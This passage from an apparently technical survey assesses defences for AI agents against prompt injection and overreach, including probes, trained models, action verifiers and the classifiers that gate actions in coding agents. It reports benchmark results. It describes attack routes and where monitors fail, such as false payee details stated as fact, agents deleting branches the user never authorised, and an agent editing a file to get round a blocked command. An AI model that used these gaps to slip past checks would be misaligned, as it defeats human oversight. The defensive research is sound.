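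On that test, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an injection scores higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test, which may have inflated the results slightly. A probe for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on material from two other benchmarks, one of which was AgentDyn, with its helpful instructions. The probes still scored at least 0.956 against two kinds of adaptive attack on the two models tested.

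The same models often followed injections that the probe could detect from their hidden states. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a warning. When *p* exceeds 0.5, their system begins the model's reasoning with a short text about resisting injections, and does the same for the next three turns. Claude Code also warns the model when a tool result looks suspicious. The table gives results for attacks from eight difficult settings and for ordinary tasks without attacks.

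| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: probe and warning | Utility: no defence | Utility: probe and warning | Utility: warning every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.0% |
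| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.1% |

Warning the model only when the probe fired preserved more utility than warning it every turn and stopped about as many attacks. A probe may be unnecessary for some models, since a plain safety reminder after every tool result lowered attack success to 0.1% with Qwen3.5-27B and 0% with Gemma-4-31B, with similar utility.

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give their customers. Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B the transcripts of other models' runs, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A firm might therefore be able to run a small open model alongside a closed one to screen the closed model's inputs.

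A high AUROC doesn't solve the problem of false alarms when attacks are rare. About a quarter of the cases in the strict test for one model, GLM-5.2, contained an attack, compared with one document in 10,000 in the illustration above. It is also not entirely clear what the probes detect. For Qwen3-8B, the description that best matched the probe's scores was that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond, and a legitimate request from Acme could also fit that description.

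### Training models to separate instructions from data

Developers can also change the model itself. StruQ puts outside data in a separate type of message and trains the model to follow only the user's instructions. *SecAlign* (2024) adds training on pairs of answers to the same injected text, which teaches the model to prefer the answer that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the attacker's. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) later found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign made agents much less useful. On WASP's web tasks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's utility fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. SecAlign's training examples always put the attack at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. Chen and colleagues instead placed about half of the attacks at the beginning, and used the original model's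 own answers as training examples. On AgentDojo, the new model had a utility of 84.5% and an attack success rate of 1.9%, compared with 59.8% and 14.7% for the original. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues measured a utility of 55.0% and an attack success rate of 9.0% for the same model, the best balance of any defence they tested.

### Filters as one layer

Many filters that did well on fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *AgentArmor* (2025) attributes the weakness of prompt-based defences partly to the fact that they still rely on a language model. Wang and colleagues report that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find effective wording, while developers still test defences mainly with fixed templates. A filter is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more authority. The firm should not raise the agent's payment limit just because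 a classifier has a low error rate on AgentDojo.

Filters can still make other controls more effective. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a later check misses 5%. If their failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks pass both. But if both rely on language models that read the same text, one well-written attack may get past both, and as many as 5% of attacks could succeed in doing so. A filter therefore helps most when the later control works differently, as the bank's list of approved payees does.

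A filter can also stop an injection that acts only through the agent's reply, which rules on tool calls do not cover. For example, an injected email could make the agent tell the bookkeeper that Acme has cancelled its invoice. A filter's alarms also give staff a record of who is trying to attack the agent, while a payment rule may block a call without leaving one.

Delimiters and the sandwich method need the least computation but give little protection. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, they changed the running time by about 5% in either direction. PromptArmor adds a model call for every tool result, so a firm might use it only for text from outside. Detection and filtering can run alongside a trained model, and Chen and colleagues regard them as complements to it.

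No filter for injected instructions will catch an altered invoice that contains only a false amount, because it has no instruction to find.

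## Verifying an action before it runs

Instead of screening what the agent reads, a verifier takes a proposed action, usually a tool call with its arguments, and tests it before the runtime carries it out. Verifiers answer one of three questions:

- Does the action meet a formal specification?
- Does it serve the user's task?
- Did untrusted content cause it?

The same payment can pass one check and fail another. Paying Birch Freight $1,900 is within the firm's limits but does not serve a request to pay Acme. Mistakenly paying Acme $1,420 serves the request and involves no attacker, but a specification that compares the payment with the $1,240 invoice would reject it.

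### Preconditions and postconditions

A *precondition* is what a piece of code may assume when it starts, and a *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. Together they form a Hoare triple:

{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

This means that if *C*pre is true when program *p* starts, *p* will finish and *C*post will then be true.

Suppose the firm writes a function that allows or denies a payment. Its precondition is that the list of past payments is complete. Its postcondition is that whenever the answer is "allow":

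1. the account is the one on the firm's list for the supplier the bookkeeper named
2. the amount equals the invoice total
3. the invoice number belongs to the invoice that Acme sent this week
4. no past payment has the same invoice number.

A test checks particular payments, while a proof covers every input that meets the precondition. If the programmer forgot the fourth condition, the proof would fail. But the proof assumes that the precondition holds. If somebody paid Acme by cheque and never recorded the payment, the function could allow a second one, and the proof would still be valid.

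### VeriGuard: proving the policy code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that writes such functions and tries to prove them before the agent starts work:

1. *Draft.* A language model reads a security request in plain language and a description of the agent. It writes a Python policy function, a list of the arguments the function needs, and the conditions the function must meet.
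2. *Clarify.* A model lists ambiguities and hidden assumptions. The user resolves them, or a model picks the most plausible reading.
3. *Test.* A model writes test cases and corrects the function until it passes them.
4. *Prove.* Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code, checks the function against its preconditions and postconditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code.

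The last two steps stop after a fixed number of failed attempts. While the agent works, VeriGuard intercepts each action, fills in the function's arguments and runs the function.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, with attacks through the user's prompt, tool results, memory and the agent's planning examples. They also tested a simpler guardrail, a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether the action complied. The table gives averages for three of the four models they used.

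| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: simple guardrail | Tasks completed: VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

No attack succeeded against either VeriGuard or the simple guardrail, but the agent completed more tasks with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached 0% before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore does not show that the proof stopped any attack that the tested code would have missed.

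In a separate test of access rules for web tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, and about 9% of its refusals were wrong. The paper reports no running times or costs.

### What the proof does not reach

The policy function needs structured values, such as a list of recipients, but an agent's data consists of prompts, tool results and drafts, so VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the values. In one of its examples, the user names a recipient without giving an address, and the model has to find the address in the output of an earlier step. If the model extracts the wrong value, a correct rule can give the wrong decision, which is also a problem in ActGov.

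If *S* is the agent's data and *f* is the model that extracts the arguments, the running system computes

*p*(*f*(*S*))

The proof covers *p* but not *f*. An attacker could also influence the extraction by planting text in the data. A designer can narrow this gap by taking values directly from the tool call where possible. The account number and amount are already separate fields in send_payment, so a model only has to extract the details of the invoice itself.

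A model also writes the conditions that Nagini proves. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check whether these conditions match the original intent. They add that Nagini may not be able to express some complex properties.

### ShieldAgent: rules about order

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) expresses rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "no payment until the user has confirmed it". GPT-4o extracts the rules from documents such as company handbooks, splits up vague ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by action, so it checks a proposed payment only against the rules about payments.

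ShieldAgent can check whether each condition in a rule is true by searching the agent's history, putting a yes-or-no question to a small trained model, or calling a content moderation service. It then writes and runs code that checks the rules. Michael and Roesner do not count such systems as deterministic, because a model that writes enforcement code remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

The final decision is probabilistic, since some extracted rules may be inaccurate. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ*ᵣ*, and the probability of a situation μ is

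*P*(μ) = (1/*Z*) · exp(sum of θ*ᵣ* over the rules that μ satisfies)

where *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares the situation with the action and the same situation without it, and allows the action if

*P*(with action) − *P*(without action) ≥ ε

Suppose a payment breaks one rule and not paying breaks none. The difference is about −0.24 if the rule's weight is 0.5, and −0.76 if the weight is 2. With ε set to −0.3, ShieldAgent would allow the payment at the lower weight and block it at the higher one, although it breaks the rule in both cases. A firm that wants an absolute limit on payees should therefore enforce it in ordinary code.

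The main test of ShieldAgent used recorded runs of web agents, including runs that attackers had diverted. ShieldAgent classified 90.4% of runs correctly when the attack went through the agent's memory and 91.7% when it went through a web page, with false-positive rates of 5.6% and 4.0%. It took 31–34 seconds per run. GPT-4o, asked directly, took under seven seconds but classified only 73–76% correctly. Because the runs were recordings, the test did not measure attack success rates.

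Chen and colleagues also used ShieldAgent to guide an agent as it worked. On GitLab, the share of successfully completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so it still broke a rule in nearly half of them.

### VeriSafe Agent: checking a tap on a phone

An agent that operates a phone taps buttons, so its verifier needs information about what each tap will do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, ask app developers to provide it by listing the facts that matter on each screen and attaching a check to the relevant buttons. When the agent taps one of these buttons, the app first reports the expected change and runs the button's normal code only after verification.

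A language model translates the user's instruction into rules before the task starts. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is roughly:

```
RestaurantInfo(name = "R")
and ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true)
-> Reserve
```

A second model translates the rules back into plain language, and a third compares the result with the instruction. The later checks use logic, except that text only needs a similarity score of 0.7 to match, so "Jan 01" can match "January 1st". This is convenient for dates but risky for payees, because a fraudster could choose a name close to "Acme".

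VeriSafe Agent responds to most mismatches with only a warning, because a value may be temporarily wrong during a correct task, as when an agent buying three apples adds them one at a time. Before a critical action, such as making a reservation, every condition must hold. However, the agent's own model marks which actions are critical, and it might omit the mark if it follows a planted instruction. A security design should therefore have the developer decide which buttons are critical.

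Lee and colleagues tested their verifier on 300 instructions across 18 apps. Half matched a recorded series of actions, and the researchers altered the other half so they did not. At its best, the verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct cases and missed 0.7% of the incorrect ones. On 25 harder tasks, its feedback raised the number completed from 10 to 19, or to 23 when the verifier had a stored list of relevant conditions. The extra cost stayed nearly constant as tasks got longer, whereas having a model review every action roughly doubled the agent's cost. None of these tests included an attacker.

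### Task Shield: does the action serve the request?

Checking an action against the user's task can work without a written specification. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract every instruction from the agent's messages and tool results. The model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction or tool call contributes to each of the user's tasks. If a tool call scores 0 for every task, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

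This threshold is lenient because any connection to the task is enough. A stricter test could block legitimate requests that depend on outside instructions, such as the paper's example "Complete my to-do list tasks". For the invoice agent, forwarding a bank statement contributes nothing to paying Acme. But an email claiming that Acme has changed banks appears to help with the payment, so Task Shield may accept the new account number.

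On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised utility under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The banking tasks had the highest remaining attack success rate, at 6.25%.

### MELON and AgentSentry: running the step again

A third group of verifiers tests what caused an action by changing the model's input and running the model again. MELON does this by masking the user's request. If it hides the bookkeeper's request and the model still proposes paying $1,900 to a stranger, something else in the context probably caused the proposal.

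Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, change the tool's result as well as the user's request. After each tool result, AgentSentry saves the agent's context and repeats the next step under up to four conditions, without carrying out any tool calls:

| | Original tool result | Tool result with embedded instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A | B |
| A question asking whether the tool result tries to control the agent | C | D |

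The main comparison is between A and B. Let *s*(A) be the share of runs under condition A that propose the pending action, and *s*(B) the share under condition B. The score is

*S* = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

With one run per condition, *S* is 1 if the action disappears when AgentSentry removes the embedded instructions and keeps the user's request. AgentSentry raises an alarm if a comparison of C and D also links those instructions to an action. It can also raise one when the scores shift over three tool results, or when the agent proposes an action that an earlier embedded instruction called for. After an alarm, it removes the instructions from the agent's context and lets the task continue.

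In one test, the user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a planted instruction to forward the user's unread email. The agent's first two steps were the same with and without the planted instruction. The third step, reading the unread email, appeared only when the instruction was present. AgentSentry blocked that step, and the agent created the lunch event.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Task Shield and MELON on a newer version of AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. These results are averages over three types of attack. The false-positive rate here is the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

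| Defence | Utility without attack | False-positive rate | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.35% | – | 50.40% | 26.17% |
| Task Shield | 71.13% | 22.68% | 53.13% | 4.93% |
| MELON | 56.70% | 23.71% | 30.25% | 0.95% |
| AgentSentry | 76.29% | 2.06% | 74.13% | 0.00% |

AgentSentry's developers ran this comparison, so the competing methods may not have had their best settings. No attack succeeded in the 949 cases per model, but the true attack success rate on similar cases could still be as high as 0.39% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

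Longer tasks were harder to defend, and 11 of 96 attacks that used memory, delayed triggers or several documents succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry's methods. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also succeeded against AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

Replaying steps takes time. With Qwen3-Max, an average harmless task took 37.95 seconds instead of 17.09 and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

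### Verifying the invoice payment

Suppose Acme's invoice has the number 1047 and the agent proposes paying $1,240. A formal check of the four conditions would work as follows:

1. *Payee.* Code looks up Acme's account on the firm's list and compares it with the account in the tool call.
2. *Amount.* A model extracts the total from the attachment, and code compares it with the amount in the call.
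3. *Invoice number.* The model extracts "1047", and code confirms that the invoice came from Acme's authenticated address this week.
4. *No earlier payment.* Code searches the bank's records for a payment to Acme with that number.

All four conditions hold, so the runtime makes the payment.

Suppose the agent misreads the total and proposes $1,420. If the model that extracts the total for the verifier reads it correctly, the second step blocks the payment. If that model makes the same mistake, the proved function compares $1,420 with $1,420 and allows the payment. Using a different model from the agent's makes a shared error less likely, and code could read the total directly if the invoice were in a structured format.

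The table gives the results one would expect from the designs of three verifiers. Nobody has tested them on this invoice.

| Change | Formal check | Task Shield | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call has $1,420, but the extracted total is $1,240 | Blocks | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| The call and the extracted total both have $1,420 | Allows | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| An email states a false account number for Acme as a fact | Blocks, using the firm's list | Probably allows | Probably allows |
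| The agent pays last month's invoice, and the extracted number is wrongly "1047" | Allows | Probably allows | Probably allows |
| An email orders a payment of $1,900 to a stranger | Blocks | Probably blocks | Probably blocks |

VeriSafe Agent would have trouble with the amount for another reason. In the simplified syntax that Lee and colleagues give, each condition compares a value in the app with a fixed value. The bookkeeper's request names Acme but no amount, so the rules would have no figure to compare with the payment.

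### After a check fails

A verifier's response affects how much work the agent completes. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
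| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

Asking the agent for a new plan is safe only if the software also blocks the original call. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo's office tasks under attack. The agent completed 92.32% of the tasks when AgentSentry cleaned the context and let it continue, but 55.36% when the run stopped at the first alarm.

### Checks after execution

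An action is easier to judge once its result is visible. On the simpler tasks that Lee and colleagues tested, a model that looked at the screen after each action did about as well as VeriSafe Agent. But checking after the action is too late to stop a payment or a message.

Checks after execution are still necessary when nobody can predict an action's result, as with a request to a remote server. Suppose an agent is paying Acme $1,240 for invoice 1047. The runtime should confirm that the bank recorded exactly one such payment before the agent sends the receipt. If the connection fails during the payment, the runtime should look for the invoice number in the bank's records before it allows another attempt.

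Whether the firm can undo an action depends on the application. The runtime can restore an edited file if it saved the old version first. AgentSentry can restore a saved copy of the agent's context, but this does not return money the bank has already sent. Undoing an action is itself an action, so it needs the same checks. Otherwise, an agent trying to remove a calendar event it created by mistake could delete someone else's.

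Some applications let the agent prepare an action without completing it. If the firm's bank supports draft payments, the agent can create a draft, and ordinary code can read it back from the bank and compare it with the invoice. The runtime releases the payment only if the two match. The agent's credentials should allow it to create drafts but not to release them.

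## Classifiers that judge whether an action is acceptable

An acceptability check uses a learned model to predict whether the user would permit an action. A verifier, by contrast, needs something to compare the action with, such as a formal rule or a clearly stated task, and many requests come with neither. For example, if the bookkeeper asks the agent to "tidy up the Acme emails", the firm may have no rule about deleting messages, and the request does not make clear whether the agent may delete last year's emails.

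Checking whether an action is acceptable is stricter than checking whether it serves the user's task, which is the test Task Shield uses. Deleting old messages serves the task of tidying a mailbox, but a bookkeeper may still need them for an audit.

The best-documented checks of this kind are for coding agents, which run too many different commands for anyone to write a rule for each.

### Three tiers in auto mode

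Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users who disliked the interruptions could switch off every prompt, which left them with no check at all. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching text, and anything the user has specifically allowed | The action runs |
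| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs, because the user can review the changes later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, sub-agents and files elsewhere on the machine | A classifier decides |

Some users give Claude Code very broad permissions, such as running any Python script. Auto mode suspends these because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them. Narrow permissions, such as running a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic says its list of permissions to suspend is incomplete.

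A separate input probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the classifier accepts.

### The two-stage classifier

In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages:

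1. *Fast filter.* The model answers only yes or no, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. *Review.* If the filter blocks the action, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step. This second answer is final.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning in the second stage runs only for the few that the first stage flags. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

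The fixed part of the prompt instructs the classifier to judge an action by its actual effects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It treats several commands joined together as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

Users can edit three other parts of the prompt. The first lists the places the classifier should trust, by default only the current code repository. The second has more than 20 rules for blocking, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and making changes that skip review or affect other people. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares.

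### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations and all tool results.

Removing the agent's explanations from the classifier's input prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion. Removing tool results keeps an attacker's text away from the classifier. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the post because the user did not ask the agent to send secrets to a stranger.

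Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and tool results, it did worse on cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design prevents the classifier from checking many facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. In the invoice task, the classifier would receive the bookkeeper's request and a payment of $1,420 to Acme, but not the invoice for $1,240, so it could not detect that the amount was wrong. It could still block a payment to Birch Freight, which nobody requested.

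A sub-agent receives its instructions from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, in case something the sub-agent read diverted it from the task. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

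### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After a false positive, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the run.

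Retries also give a dangerous action more chances. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier will often give the same answer to similar commands. The instruction not to work around a block should also help, but it works only if the model follows it.

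### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

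The 17% figure corresponds to about nine of the 52 cases. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 9% to 30%

so the classifier might miss one dangerous action in eleven or nearly one in three. The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, which may make its 6.6% look better than it would on new ones.

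In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier treats the request as permission. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. The bookkeeper's firm could have the same problem if its classifier treated last week's approval of a payment to Birch Freight as approval of today's. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

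Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

### Apollo Research and the new default

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether the destination for new code is public, private or trusted.

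Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the second set is better evidence that the changes work on new attacks. Neither result replaces the 17% from the 52 earlier cases, because those came from agents that were trying to help, while Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious. An attempt to steal secrets may be easier to recognise than an overzealous deletion.

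Anthropic has also added *hard denies*, which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is supposed to block these actions even if the user asks for them, and an organisation can add its own hard denies. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls in a forbidden category, so a hard deny is weaker than a rule in ordinary code.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. Anthropic justified the change partly by citing a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, and an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same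 plans the following week.

The risk is greater when no one is supervising the agent. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a scheduled routine can run with every credential connected to the user's account while a classifier approves its actions.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits were easy to misread. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could cover, and how much damage a mistake could do. Fixed rules determined which items the user had authorised. In one case, the user asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers. The request covered three of the user's own jobs but not a fourth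 job, which had a matching ticket number but belonged to someone else.

The agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated commands. It attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 93 file edits in the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
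| 160 actions that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

The file edits belong to the second tier, so the classifier never received them. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it instead edited the project file that listed the stored files. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check. Anthropic allows such edits because the user can review them through version control, but that review comes too late if another program has already acted on the edited file.

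Editing a local list would not delete anything from a real storage service, so the test probably overstates the danger of this gap for ordinary programming. The gap is more serious for projects whose files control live systems, such as settings files that a server loads automatically.

The classifier's own miss rate of 70.3% is harder to discount. Two of the four tasks resemble incidents that Anthropic had given as examples of what auto mode blocks, yet auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request was broadest. These figures are weak evidence for that explanation, because their confidence intervals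 overlap and the mix of tasks differed. A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that the classifier does not receive tool results, which usually show who owns a job.

The classifier became stricter in high-risk settings but not much more accurate. It missed 74.7% of the actions it should have blocked, down from 88.1%, and blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, up from 9.2%.

Auto mode also made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed safely. The rate was 29.7% without permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once per setting, so the difference could be due to chance.

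They warn against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. The results describe auto mode in April 2026, before the August announcement of changes that gave the classifier more information.

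### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system, but it relies more on a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit certain folders, and run local commands without approval. When it needs to go beyond these limits, a second agent, instead of a person, reviews the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that the second agent reviews, including commands that need wider access, blocked network connections, edits to other folders, visits to new websites, and some calls to outside tools.

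This reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, it gets relevant tool results and the updates the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does, so it could check who owns a computing job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But an attacker's text can reach the reviewer through a tool result, and the agent's updates can make a dangerous action seem reasonable.

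If the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, and Codex instructs the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user. The current turn ends after three consecutive refusals, or ten in the latest 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but may refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

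*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. This measures agreement with the staff, who may have approved some dangerous requests. In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection led the agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate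 for prompt injection fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the additional misses were not very serious.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and auto mode missed 17%, but one test used synthetic cases and the other used real ones. Auto-review also has the gap that Ji and colleagues found, since the agent can edit files in its permitted folders without review. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

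### Predicting one person's choices

Organisations and users can edit the policies in both products, but neither company describes a model that learns what a particular person usually allows. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model for decisions about sharing data.

In one study, 205 people in the United States were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time", and "never". In five of the questions, some of the data was unnecessary for the task.

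The model combines two methods. The first, *collaborative filtering*, is common in systems that recommend films or products. It represents each person *u* and each request *r* as a list of numbers, **e**ᵤ and **e**ᵣ, and calculates

*s* = **e**ᵤ · **e**ᵣ

A high score means people with similar past choices tended to allow this kind of request. The second method gives a language model the person's past choices, age, education and views on privacy, and the most confident results from the first method. The model then predicts "allow" or "deny" and outputs a confidence level.

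Wu and colleagues tested the model on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 participants:

| Past queries available for each person | Requests covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | All | 77.7% |
| 4–16 | All | 85.1% |
| 4–16, high-confidence predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants chose "always" in 69.3% of these answers, so a system that allowed everything would have been slightly more accurate than the model with no history. With the full history, the model granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. The test left out all answers that included "ask next time", which are probably harder to predict.

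The model did badly on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it was right 59.1% of the time and refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. It also did badly on people whose choices varied by subject. One participant generally shared data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social media. The model predicted this person's choices with 49.0% accuracy.

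How confident a system should be before it allows something depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that sharing data wrongly is 50 times as bad as refusing wrongly, and that the user would agree with probability *q*. Allowing the request has the lower expected cost only if

50(1 − *q*) < *q*

which means that *q* must be above about 98%. An average accuracy of 94.4% is too low for such a decision, but it may be enough for sharing someone's taste in films.

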